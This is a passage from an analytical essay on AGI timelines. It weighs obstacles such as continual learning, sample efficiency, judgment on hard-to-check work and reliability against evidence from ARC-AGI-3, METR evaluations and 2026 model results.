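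A list of steps can also leave out other routes. In the forum discussion of the 2043 estimate, one critic compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. The true chance is 50%, but this method gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Christiano thinks AI that can automate research and development would radically shorten the wait for AGI. Such AI could work on several of the remaining steps.

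Finally, long lists of steps lower the product because people rarely feel entitled to give a step a probability as high as 98%. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%. Sanders said their final figure was so small precisely because they were uncertain about the individual steps. That should have worried them, because being unsure about ten separate questions is an odd reason to be 99.6% sure of the overall answer.

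Yudkowsky recommends never using this kind of reasoning. That goes too far, since the argument from trends is also a chain of premises, and judging it requires asking how likely they are to all be true together. It is better to keep the list short and check whether each step is necessary.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, inflating a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. Skeptics risk this when they list obstacles, because a single lasting obstacle is enough to delay AGI. Suppose there are four, each with a 20% chance of holding AGI back past 2036. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), which is enough to justify a long timeline. If one discovery would remove all four, the chance is only 20%. Several modest obstacles can therefore justify a long timeline together when none could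 alone, but only if they are largely separate problems.

### Obstacles nobody has thought of

A skeptic might also say that an unforeseen obstacle will delay AGI. Bouchard cites David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of future science would amount to creating it. But Byrnes is right that "nobody can know how long it will take" is no reason to think it will take long.

Past forecasting errors are a better reason to allow for unforeseen obstacles. Problems nobody foresaw upset Moravec's forecast, which he based on computing power, and many engineers working on self-driving cars expected them to be widespread long ago. An obstacle nobody can describe can't meet the five conditions, but a forecaster can still lower the probability of AGI soon to allow for one.

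If someone puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 60%, judging only by the known problems, a 17% chance of a decisive unforeseen obstacle lowers it to 50%. Starting from 80%, it would take a 38% chance of such an obstacle to reach 50%. Getting from 60% to Bouchard's 0.1% would take a 99.8% chance, and justifying that figure would require knowing a great deal about an obstacle no one has identified.

Brendan Halstead cut his estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, in effect allowing a one-in-seven chance that an unforeseen problem would delay it. A larger allowance is reasonable for AGI, because it covers far more than coding and forecasts of it have a much worse record. An allowance of one in three would be cautious but defensible, and would lower an 80% chance of AGI by 2036 to 53%.

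Surprises can also bring AGI closer, as the AI Futures forecasters found in November. Unforeseen obstacles are much of the reason researchers have failed to build AGI for 70 years, so anyone who starts from a low prior because of those failures has already counted them. Lowering the probability again for unforeseen obstacles would count the same evidence twice.

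## Whether AI can learn on the job and from few examples

A new employee may be little use for the first few weeks and hard to replace after a year, because doing the job has changed what they know and how they work. Today's AI models don't improve this way. They lack continual learning, which is the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after training ends, without losing earlier skills. Skeptics cite this gap more than any other. They also criticize models' poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill.

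### Why models don't keep what they learn

Because a model's weights stay fixed after training, anything it learns later has to stay in its context, the text and other data it can use when choosing its next word. If someone rewrites the first four paragraphs of a model's draft and explains what was wrong with them, the model will often write a better fifth, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories.

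An obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model works. The trouble is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages old skills because the same weights serve both. A toy model with only two weights shows how this happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the model has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and both its weights are 1. It then trains on a new example, where (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, only the first weight affects the error, and training raises that weight to 3. The model now gets the new example right but gives 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both examples, so the model forgot the first only because it trained on them one after the other.

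Mixing old examples in with the new ones prevents this, but it requires repeating a lot of training whenever there is something new to learn.

### Patel's argument about workers

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found them mediocre even at short language tasks, such as choosing clips. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, but he had no way to teach a model to improve like that. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as well as a person does.

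The usual substitute for memory is a file of notes that the model writes for its next session. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who get one session each. Each student writes down what went wrong, and the next, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries. Patel thinks no set of notes would let a student play well on the first attempt, however many students had added to it.

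Jobs are full of small skills like this. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) uses the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to recognize macrophages. But the job includes many such tasks, which differ between laboratories, and nobody has to build a training program for each one before hiring a biologist.

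The same essay points out that the companies pay experts to produce training material on using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. It argues that this would be pointless if they were about to have an AI that could learn these things at work. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company might want a better product this year even if it expected to solve continual learning next year, and an AI needs some basic competence before anyone will give it work to learn from.

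Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He expects this because he now thinks AI will soon do most AI research, and that this research will supply what today's models lack. He has not concluded that today's models can learn like people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

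### Learning by imitation and learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, makes a more basic criticism. He says the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because everyone assumed that learning was continual. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also believes the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator, so anything a system learns in advance will be an approximation it has to keep correcting.

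Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say next rather than what will happen next. Training the model with reinforcement learning doesn't satisfy him either, because people design the tasks and the model never explores the world for its own purposes. He is right that models in use don't learn from their experience in any lasting way, but his view goes too far as a description of training. When a model in training writes a program, runs it and gets an error, the error is a real consequence of what it did, and reinforcement learning changes its weights as a result.

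Steven Byrnes argues that a system trained by imitation can't become an open-ended learner. A model trained on records of thousands of people learning chess, from their first games to mastery, could learn to play like a beginner or a master, and perhaps even to imitate the usual improvement from one to the other. To go further than any of those people, it would need to change between games in response to what had happened, as their brains did. If its weights were fixed, it would have to keep everything it learned this way in its context.

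Byrnes also points out that when people want an AI to run a restaurant, they suggest collecting thousands of restaurateurs' emails or building a simulated restaurant for it to practice in. No human owner has ever needed either. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and those who want to run a restaurant work out how.

The best reply to Byrnes is that models already learn quite a lot within a session, including things that nobody in their training data did. Reinforcement learning can also reward a method that no person has used, so it is not imitation. His argument is therefore weaker against current models than against a model that had only been pretrained. He could still be right about learning that builds on itself for years, which is far more than a session can hold.

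People who run AI companies have similar doubts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "very fundamental". He thought a period of progress through scaling was giving way to one of research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named three missing pieces: continual learning, world models (internal models of how the world works and responds to actions), and deliberate reasoning and planning. Progress on reasoning and planning has been rapid. Both men have an interest in selling research, but also in sounding close to success, so their doubts deserve some weight.

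### Longer contexts and better notes

Optimists reply that the weights may not need to change. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their salary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel considers the suggestion that the experience from those six months could go into the model's context.

Whether six months of an employee's experience would fit in a model's context depends on the kind of experience. Someone who reads and hears 2,000 words an hour takes in about two million words over six months, or 1,000 working hours, which is no more than a few times what the longest contexts already hold. But an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so six months of it would take about a billion.

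A model also has to store a record of its calculations for each token in context. In Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, that record is 320 kilobytes per token. The table applies this figure to both cases.

| What the computer has to store | Tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | | 140 gigabytes |
| One hour of video | 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
| Six months of words | about 2.7 million | about 860 gigabytes |
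| Six months of video | 1 billion | 320,000 gigabytes |

Newer designs store much less per token, but they would need to store thousands of times less for the last row to be practical. Training compresses text far more, with Llama's weights holding about 0.075 bits for each token it trained on, around 35 million times less than its context uses per token. Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, because people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons from each day, without remembering every word.

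Models also work less well with long contexts than with short ones. Patel quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that a model may do worse when its contexts are much longer than those it was trained on. Patel wonders why training on short tasks should prepare a model to build a business from scratch if it doesn't fully prepare the model for long tasks.

The clearest recent test of note-taking comes from ARC Prize, where GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games in two setups. In one, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

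| Astra's reasoning setting | Notes only | Preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This supports Patel's complaint about notes, since even one of the best models did much worse when it had to rely on them. But it suggests that he is too quick to conclude that the weights must change, because better memory software closed almost the whole gap with the weights still fixed. It also used about half as many tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

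The main weakness of this test is that its games are short. Human participants attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, and six months of work is about 6,000 times as long as one game. Condensing such a long history loses details that later turn out to matter. In 2025 Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Models now finish tasks that take a person a week, so their memory has clearly improved since then, but learning a job takes much longer than a week.

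### Changing the weights during use

Companies already update models by replacing them. Anthropic, for example, replaced Claude Opus 4.5 after only three months. Each new version can have skills and general knowledge that the last one lacked, but it still won't have learned how a particular firm wants its invoices prepared. New versions can also take months to reach the public. Patel notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June.

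A few products learn faster. The programming tool Cursor has a model that predicts which edits a programmer will accept, and it learns from more than 400 million requests a day. This works because every user supplies examples of the same task. No single user produces nearly that much data, and Patel had seen no product whose model learned different things for different people. Poor sample efficiency is an obstacle to continual learning here because a month in one office can teach a person a lot but provides very little data for a method that needs millions of examples.

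One promising way around this is on-policy self-distillation. It works roughly like this:

1. A model works on a real project for a long session and learns useful things in its context.
2. A fresh copy, without that context, attempts similar work.
3. At each token the fresh copy writes, the software compares its predictions with those of the experienced copy.
4. Training adjusts the fresh copy's weights to bring its predictions closer.

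Suppose the experienced copy has learned that a firm puts a project code on every invoice. It might give the code a 90% chance of coming next where the fresh copy gives it 5%, and training narrows the gap. An answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning might provide one reward at the end. Nobody has to write a test for the work. Patel also expects the model to forget less, because this method changes the weights only as far as the new behavior requires.

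If the model drew the wrong lesson during the session, this method will make the mistake permanent. Also, once the fresh copy makes an error, the rest of its answer follows from it, so the comparisons stop being useful. To address this, researchers have proposed having the experienced copy rewrite the answer from the error onward.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there. A system called EfficientZero did this for Atari games. After two hours of real play, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for as long, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But an office and the people in it are much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

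Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive. A chip works efficiently when it runs the same weights for many requests at once, and Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 requests at a time. One person using a private copy could pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. Large companies could afford their own versions long before individuals could, though smaller add-on sets of weights might reduce the cost.

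Several groups were working on these problems in late 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a startup that aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model can use as much knowledge of the company as an employee gains in several years. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* (2026) covers FAME, a University of Alberta team's framework for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Sutton, who has co-founded a company called Oak Lab, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's continual backpropagation algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly resets a few of a network's least useful units, but its best-known results are on a different problem, networks' tendency to lose the ability to learn anything new.

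Researchers therefore have many methods to try, but nobody has publicly shown a large model that spent months in a job, kept getting better at it and retained its other skills. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some encouraging evidence about continual learning, according to Transformer, but more than a year later Patel still needs a human video editor.

### How much more data models need

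Patel estimates that models' sample efficiency during training is about a millionth of a person's. A child who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, encounters about 210 million words by age 18. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times as many. The largest models train on considerably more, and the ratio would reach a million at 210 trillion tokens.

These ratios are based only on words, but children also learn from what they see. If an hour of sight counts as a million tokens, the same as an hour of video, a child takes in about 105 billion tokens by age 18, and Llama's data is only 140 times as large. That probably overstates how much vision contributes, because people blind from birth learn to talk and reason well without it.

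A model also learns much more than any person does, including law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, so part of its extra data goes toward that extra knowledge. Evolution also gave the child a brain that is ready to learn, although the genome is too small to contain much detailed knowledge. We can therefore be confident that people learn from less data, but "a million times" is far too precise for what we know.

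For most purposes, the cost of all this data matters less than the ratio suggests, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Needing so much data is a bigger problem in work where the data doesn't exist and a learner has to get a lot from a few attempts. Nobody can run the same election campaign a thousand times to see which speech worked, and someone who starts a business may wait years to find out whether the plan was good.

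### Chollet's tests of unfamiliar problems

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test should use problems the system hasn't practiced. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that need no language or specialist knowledge. In one puzzle from the first version, an example shows a black grid on which green lines form closed loops, then the same grid with the black squares inside the loops turned yellow. After a few examples, the test-taker has to apply the rule, which most people see at once, to a new grid.

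Language models were very bad at these puzzles until they could reason at length. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first set, using an enormous amount of computation. AI systems had nearly mastered the harder second set by March 2026, when ARC Prize released the third.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the small games that Astra played, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. When Astra was allowed to run its own code in this game, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. Then it added the rules of combat, modeled how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

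The score accounts for how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random will do badly even if it eventually wins. Anyone can play the public games, but ARC Prize keeps the semi-private ones for its own tests.

| System | Date | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Semi-private | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Semi-private | 0.43% |
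| Tycho | July 2026 | Public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, notes only | September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, preserved reasoning | September 2026 | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the spring results. Tycho, which appears on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, is a language model inside software built for such games. It writes its theory of the game as a program and tries to disprove the theory before relying on it. Its run cost about $3,000, compared with about $19,000 for Astra's best run. ARC Prize's human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

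Astra also needed 52% fewer actions per level than the typical person, on average. This is strong evidence that a model can learn something small and new from very little experience. It doesn't show that the model became a good learner efficiently, because it first went through months of training, in which companies could have included thousands of practice games similar to the public ones. People also bring years of experience to the games, but that experience doesn't usually include so many similar games.

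Chollet has said that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This is harder to believe now that a descendant of those models has mastered the test Chollet's organization designed to expose their weaknesses. A skeptic can reasonably ask for a test with longer, messier games. In November, Patel still listed how quickly people master new video games among their main advantages over AI, and that advantage may hold for commercial games that take dozens of hours.

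That advantage may not last either. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but that he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, during 2027. If Erdil is right about both, an inability to learn new games quickly will not be what holds AGI back.

### Whether new proofs go beyond the training data

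Some critics say that models can only recombine what they have read. Taken literally, the mathematics of 2026 refutes this.

But the way OpenAI's system found its Navier–Stokes proof limits what else we can conclude from it. Thousands of agents could try ideas and discard those that failed, and a computer could check the final argument. With such reliable feedback, a system can reach results far outside its training data. An AI trying to learn a firm's unwritten customs gets much less feedback and may not be able to tell whether it has learned them correctly.

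Solving a problem also takes a different ability from inventing the ideas that make it worth asking. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes in his essay on mathematics and AI development, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does because companies mainly want methods that work. Both points seem right. Ord gives good reason to doubt that current systems match the best mathematicians at everything, but Patel's argument suggests this weakness won't stop them from improving AI.

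A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900 and see whether it could come up with relativity. Sutton's supporters expect the model to fail. Patel proposes a similar test, with a cutoff of 1700, as a measure of progress.

None of this bears much on continual learning. A model with fixed weights that proves a theorem on Monday will have no record of the proof on Tuesday unless someone puts it into the model's context or trains a later version on it.

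### How long these obstacles could last

Of the two obstacles, continual learning is the better reason to expect a long timeline. AGI has to do work that people learn on the job, so it must retain what it learns, and current systems can't do this over months. They are improving on projects that last days or weeks, but there is little evidence about anything longer. Workarounds may be enough for jobs that leave a full written record, such as programming, but they look much less promising for jobs that depend on watching, listening and gradually developing judgment.

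The weakest part of the skeptics' case is the claim that a solution will take more than a decade. Skeptics can point out that researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s, and by Lindy's law a problem that has lasted 37 years has only a 21% chance of ending within the next ten. But for most of that time nobody had a model useful enough to deploy in a workplace. Companies now have such models and a very large financial incentive to let them learn on the job.

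Patel describes what a first version of on-the-job learning might look like at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, the person approves or rejects the result, and the model absorbs the lessons from approved work into its weights. A clumsy version doesn't seem to require a new paradigm, since it would use the same models, chips and training methods. But it might still learn much more slowly than a person, or forget too much to be reliable.

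Automated research could shorten the wait, but it's uncertain by how much. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and to make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models themselves very different in nature. If the missing piece is a deep idea, faster engineering will help less than Patel expects.

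Weak sample efficiency could also slow automated research, because an AI that discovers a new technique has no human writing about it to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this handicap would be about the same at every stage, so each step might take 50% longer while progress still accelerated. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5. The total would rise from 21 months to about 32, a serious delay but far less than a decade.

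Sample efficiency by itself is a weaker obstacle, because AGI may not need to match people at it. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime of learning, and that companies will soon train models with 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. With that much computing power, an AI that learned as much as a person from the same examples and computation could become vastly superhuman, so one that learned much less efficiently could still reach AGI. Within a session, Astra has already closed the gap on short games, where scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about five months. The gap in training remains enormous, and matters most where data is scarce.

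Continual learning and sample efficiency are overlapping obstacles, since a model that could learn from a single month in one office would have mostly solved both. Someone could reasonably give continual learning a one-in-five chance of holding AGI back past 2036, but it would be a mistake to add sample efficiency as an independent one-in-five chance, which would bring the total to 36%.

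## Whether progress carries over to work that is hard to check

An AI that could learn on the job would still need some way to tell whether it was doing the job well. A programmer finds out in seconds, when the tests pass or fail, but an editor may wait a year to learn whether cutting a chapter was a good idea, and may never be sure. Many skeptics think AI's recent gains are mostly confined to work that is easy to check, like programming, because companies can train it most easily there. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, calls this the argument he hears most often against imminent superintelligence.

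### Why training favors checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a model tries a programming problem 16 times and four of its programs pass the tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write programs like those four. Companies can repeat this on a huge number of problems because a computer runs the tests quickly and at almost no cost.

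Scoring is much harder when the task is to criticize a philosophical argument. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), experts rated such criticisms, and even short ones took about 5 to 15 minutes each. At ten minutes each, scoring a million attempts would take 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. Experts also disagree, and a model can learn to exploit whatever its graders happen to like, such as a confident tone.

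Slow feedback is a separate problem. If a laboratory's research direction fails after two years, the laboratory gets one result for thousands of decisions, and perhaps nobody knows which of them was the mistake.

Most benchmarks have the same bias as the training. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they consist of well-defined tasks with easily verified results, while much of people's work is neither well defined nor easy to verify. Scores could therefore keep rising while AI barely improved at such work. The speed-up that Epoch AI found after 2024 was in measures dominated by programming and mathematics.

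Todd replies that skeptics confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check work with AI improving slowly at it. If AI is two years behind on such work but improves as fast as it does on easy-to-check work, AGI comes two years later than one would predict from benchmarks. If it improves half as fast, the gap keeps growing, and the delay could be much longer.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a realistic AI research task because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a test might give misleading results.

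Press accounts of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal describes the failure as falling short of what METR would need to use a design in its own work. Both reports could be true if the bar is lower than that. On that reading, the designs improved a lot in a year but were still not good enough to use.

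In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used Cooper and colleagues' dataset for this purpose in its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 criticisms of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other subjects. Experts rated each criticism from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether its claims were correct, how central its target was to the position, and how much it weakened the position.

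One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The stronger of two criticisms is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The other criticism, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because that premise only reports what someone believes.

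The three experts rated the strength of the bad criticism 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

The scoring method compares pairs of criticisms of the same position. If a model ranks a pair in the opposite order from the experts, its loss is the difference between the experts' two ratings. That loss is 0.9 if the experts rated the criticisms 0.95 and 0.05, but only 0.05 if they rated them 0.35 and 0.30. The model's error is its average loss over all pairs and positions.

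These scores are an imperfect measure of judgment. One researcher, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so scoring well mostly means agreeing with her. Models could also learn shortcuts, because the long criticisms that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. Such shortcuts make it more significant that models still scored below people, but they also mean that a model could match people's scores without being good at philosophy.

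METR's earlier evaluations found a similar contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

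Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests, according to Newsroom America. He was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks, and said understanding this properly will take much more work. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". With so few of these tasks, METR can't yet say how fast models are improving at judgment.

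### How companies could train judgment

One approach is to break a vague standard into many checkable parts. For a legal memo, an expert might list 20 requirements, such as naming the right statute and noting that a deadline has passed. A second model could then check the memo against the list. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made training data, uses such lists for its AI Productivity Index, which covers banking, consulting, law and medicine. GPT-5 had the highest score, 67%, on the 2025 version, which had 400 cases.

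Such lists let a computer score a surprising amount of professional work. But the expert has to foresee what a good answer will contain. A memo could satisfy all 20 requirements and still recommend a lawsuit that any sensible partner would advise against. An original answer might get no credit for its best idea.

A company can also let one model judge another's work without a list. This only requires judging to be easier than producing, as it often is for people, who can recognize a good novel without being able to write one. The judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but its systematic mistakes don't. For example, a judge with Opus 4's opinion of the Aunt Dahlia criticism would train other models to write more criticisms like it.

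Cooper and colleagues' dataset therefore measures whether models are good enough judges to train other models where no answer key exists, which is more important than their skill at philosophy. Todd extends the trend in scores since 2023 and finds that models would match the human experts in the first half of 2028. If that happens, arguments could become much easier to score, but it would not shorten the wait for results that take years to arrive.

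Todd also argues that AI doesn't need good judgment to get past this obstacle. A better learning algorithm would let a model learn judgment from far fewer examples, and finding such an algorithm is probably a checkable task, because researchers can measure how much data or computation it saves. He thinks this could happen in as little as a year.

This is the most important reply because it suggests how AI's strongest area could improve its weakest. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives it some support. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further. But someone still has to choose what the search should optimize. An algorithm that learns games or code from less data might not learn editorial judgment that way, and Mythos 5 did badly at choosing the right measure of success. People can make that choice for now, which slows the process but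 doesn't stop it.

### Evidence that gains carry over

Todd collects examples of progress on work that people usually think of as hard to check:

- On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
- Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.
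- Readers of a New York Times quiz preferred AI-written text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.
- About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and such books earn about 10% of revenue.

Together, these examples make it hard to argue that AI is improving only at code and mathematics, but they differ a lot as evidence of judgment. A short passage doesn't test whether an author can sustain a novel, and a person may have planned the book that AI partly wrote. Todd also cites *TasteVal*, the test of research taste, but its tasks gave unusually quick and clear feedback.

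These examples also can't show why the models improved. Their skill at law might have carried over from mathematics and code, or companies might have trained them on thousands of legal tasks with lists of requirements. If the skill carried over, we should expect similar gains in work that nobody has trained them for. If it came from direct training, each new field will need its own training.

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to take two identical models, give one extra training on checkable tasks only, and compare their judgment. Two weaker comparisons suggest that the transfer is partial. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were better at rating arguments. But letting a model reason at length first usually didn't help, even though reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had greatly improved that skill. Showing the model worked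 examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes, so part of the problem may have been that the models weren't using an ability they had.

The second comparison is Epoch AI's finding that progress did not speed up on the unusual programming tasks in WeirdML. If the gains don't carry over fully from ordinary to unusual programming, there is little reason to expect them to carry over fully to strategy or editing. Creative writing hasn't improved with every release either. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.8 was briefly a step backward in readers' side-by-side ratings.

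Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report two results from the same autumn that fit this pattern. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But when Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, it concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

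The data on real work at OpenAI and Google is still the evidence that most favors the skeptics. Faisal, summarizing Naam, gives horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes (adjusted) at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12.9 doublings. The table shows how long that would take from October 2026.

| Doubling time on real work | Years to a working year at 80% success | Date |
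|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.9 | Summer 2030 |
| 7 months | 7.5 | Spring 2034 |
| 9.5 months | 10.2 | End of 2036 |
| 12 months | 12.9 | Late 2039 |

A low starting point justifies a long timeline only if growth is also slow. OpenAI's horizon grew slowly between June and October, but four months is too short to establish a doubling time of ten months or more.

Judgment clearly meets the first two conditions for an obstacle that could support a long timeline, because AGI needs it and current models have less of it than people do. It probably fails the third, because models have improved on nearly every existing test of judgment. The case for a delay of more than a few years therefore depends on the kind of judgment these tests leave out, which people develop over years of seeing how their decisions turn out.

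### How far reliability lags behind

METR's best-known figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed at every second assignment. Kwa and colleagues observed in 2025 that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. The simplest way to model this is to assume that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length L is

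P(success) = 0.5^(L/h)

A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, and one twice as long has a 25% chance. To find the length at which the AI succeeds 99% of the time, set the left side to 0.99 and solve for L:

L = h × log(0.99) / log(0.5) ≈ h/69

The 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, because 69 is about 2 to the power of 6.1. The table shows the formula's results for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level of GPT-6 Astra.

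| Success rate | Longest task | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months |

On this model, AI still reaches high reliability, but later, because the time horizons for all success rates double equally fast. If AI can do a year-long task half the time in May 2028, it can do one 99% of the time in March 2030. With a doubling time of seven months, the dates are January 2030 and August 2033. Errors in METR's human completion times would hardly change this lag, because it depends only on the doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found to be robust to such errors.

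The data fit this model only roughly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but tdo gives METR's figure as 25. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, should have succeeded on more than 99.6% of tasks that take people under four minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's benchmark, reports that Claude succeeded on 98% of them. On tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, Claude succeeded 94% of the time, at the low end of what the formula predicts.

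Length also explains little about failures on short tasks. If mistakes came at a constant, low rate, AI would fail 30-minute tasks almost 15 times as often as two-minute ones. But Nguyen and Fithian found that the two are almost equally difficult for AI. Many of these failures must therefore have other causes, such as gaps in the model's knowledge. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, for example, which a model can do in the first minute of a task.

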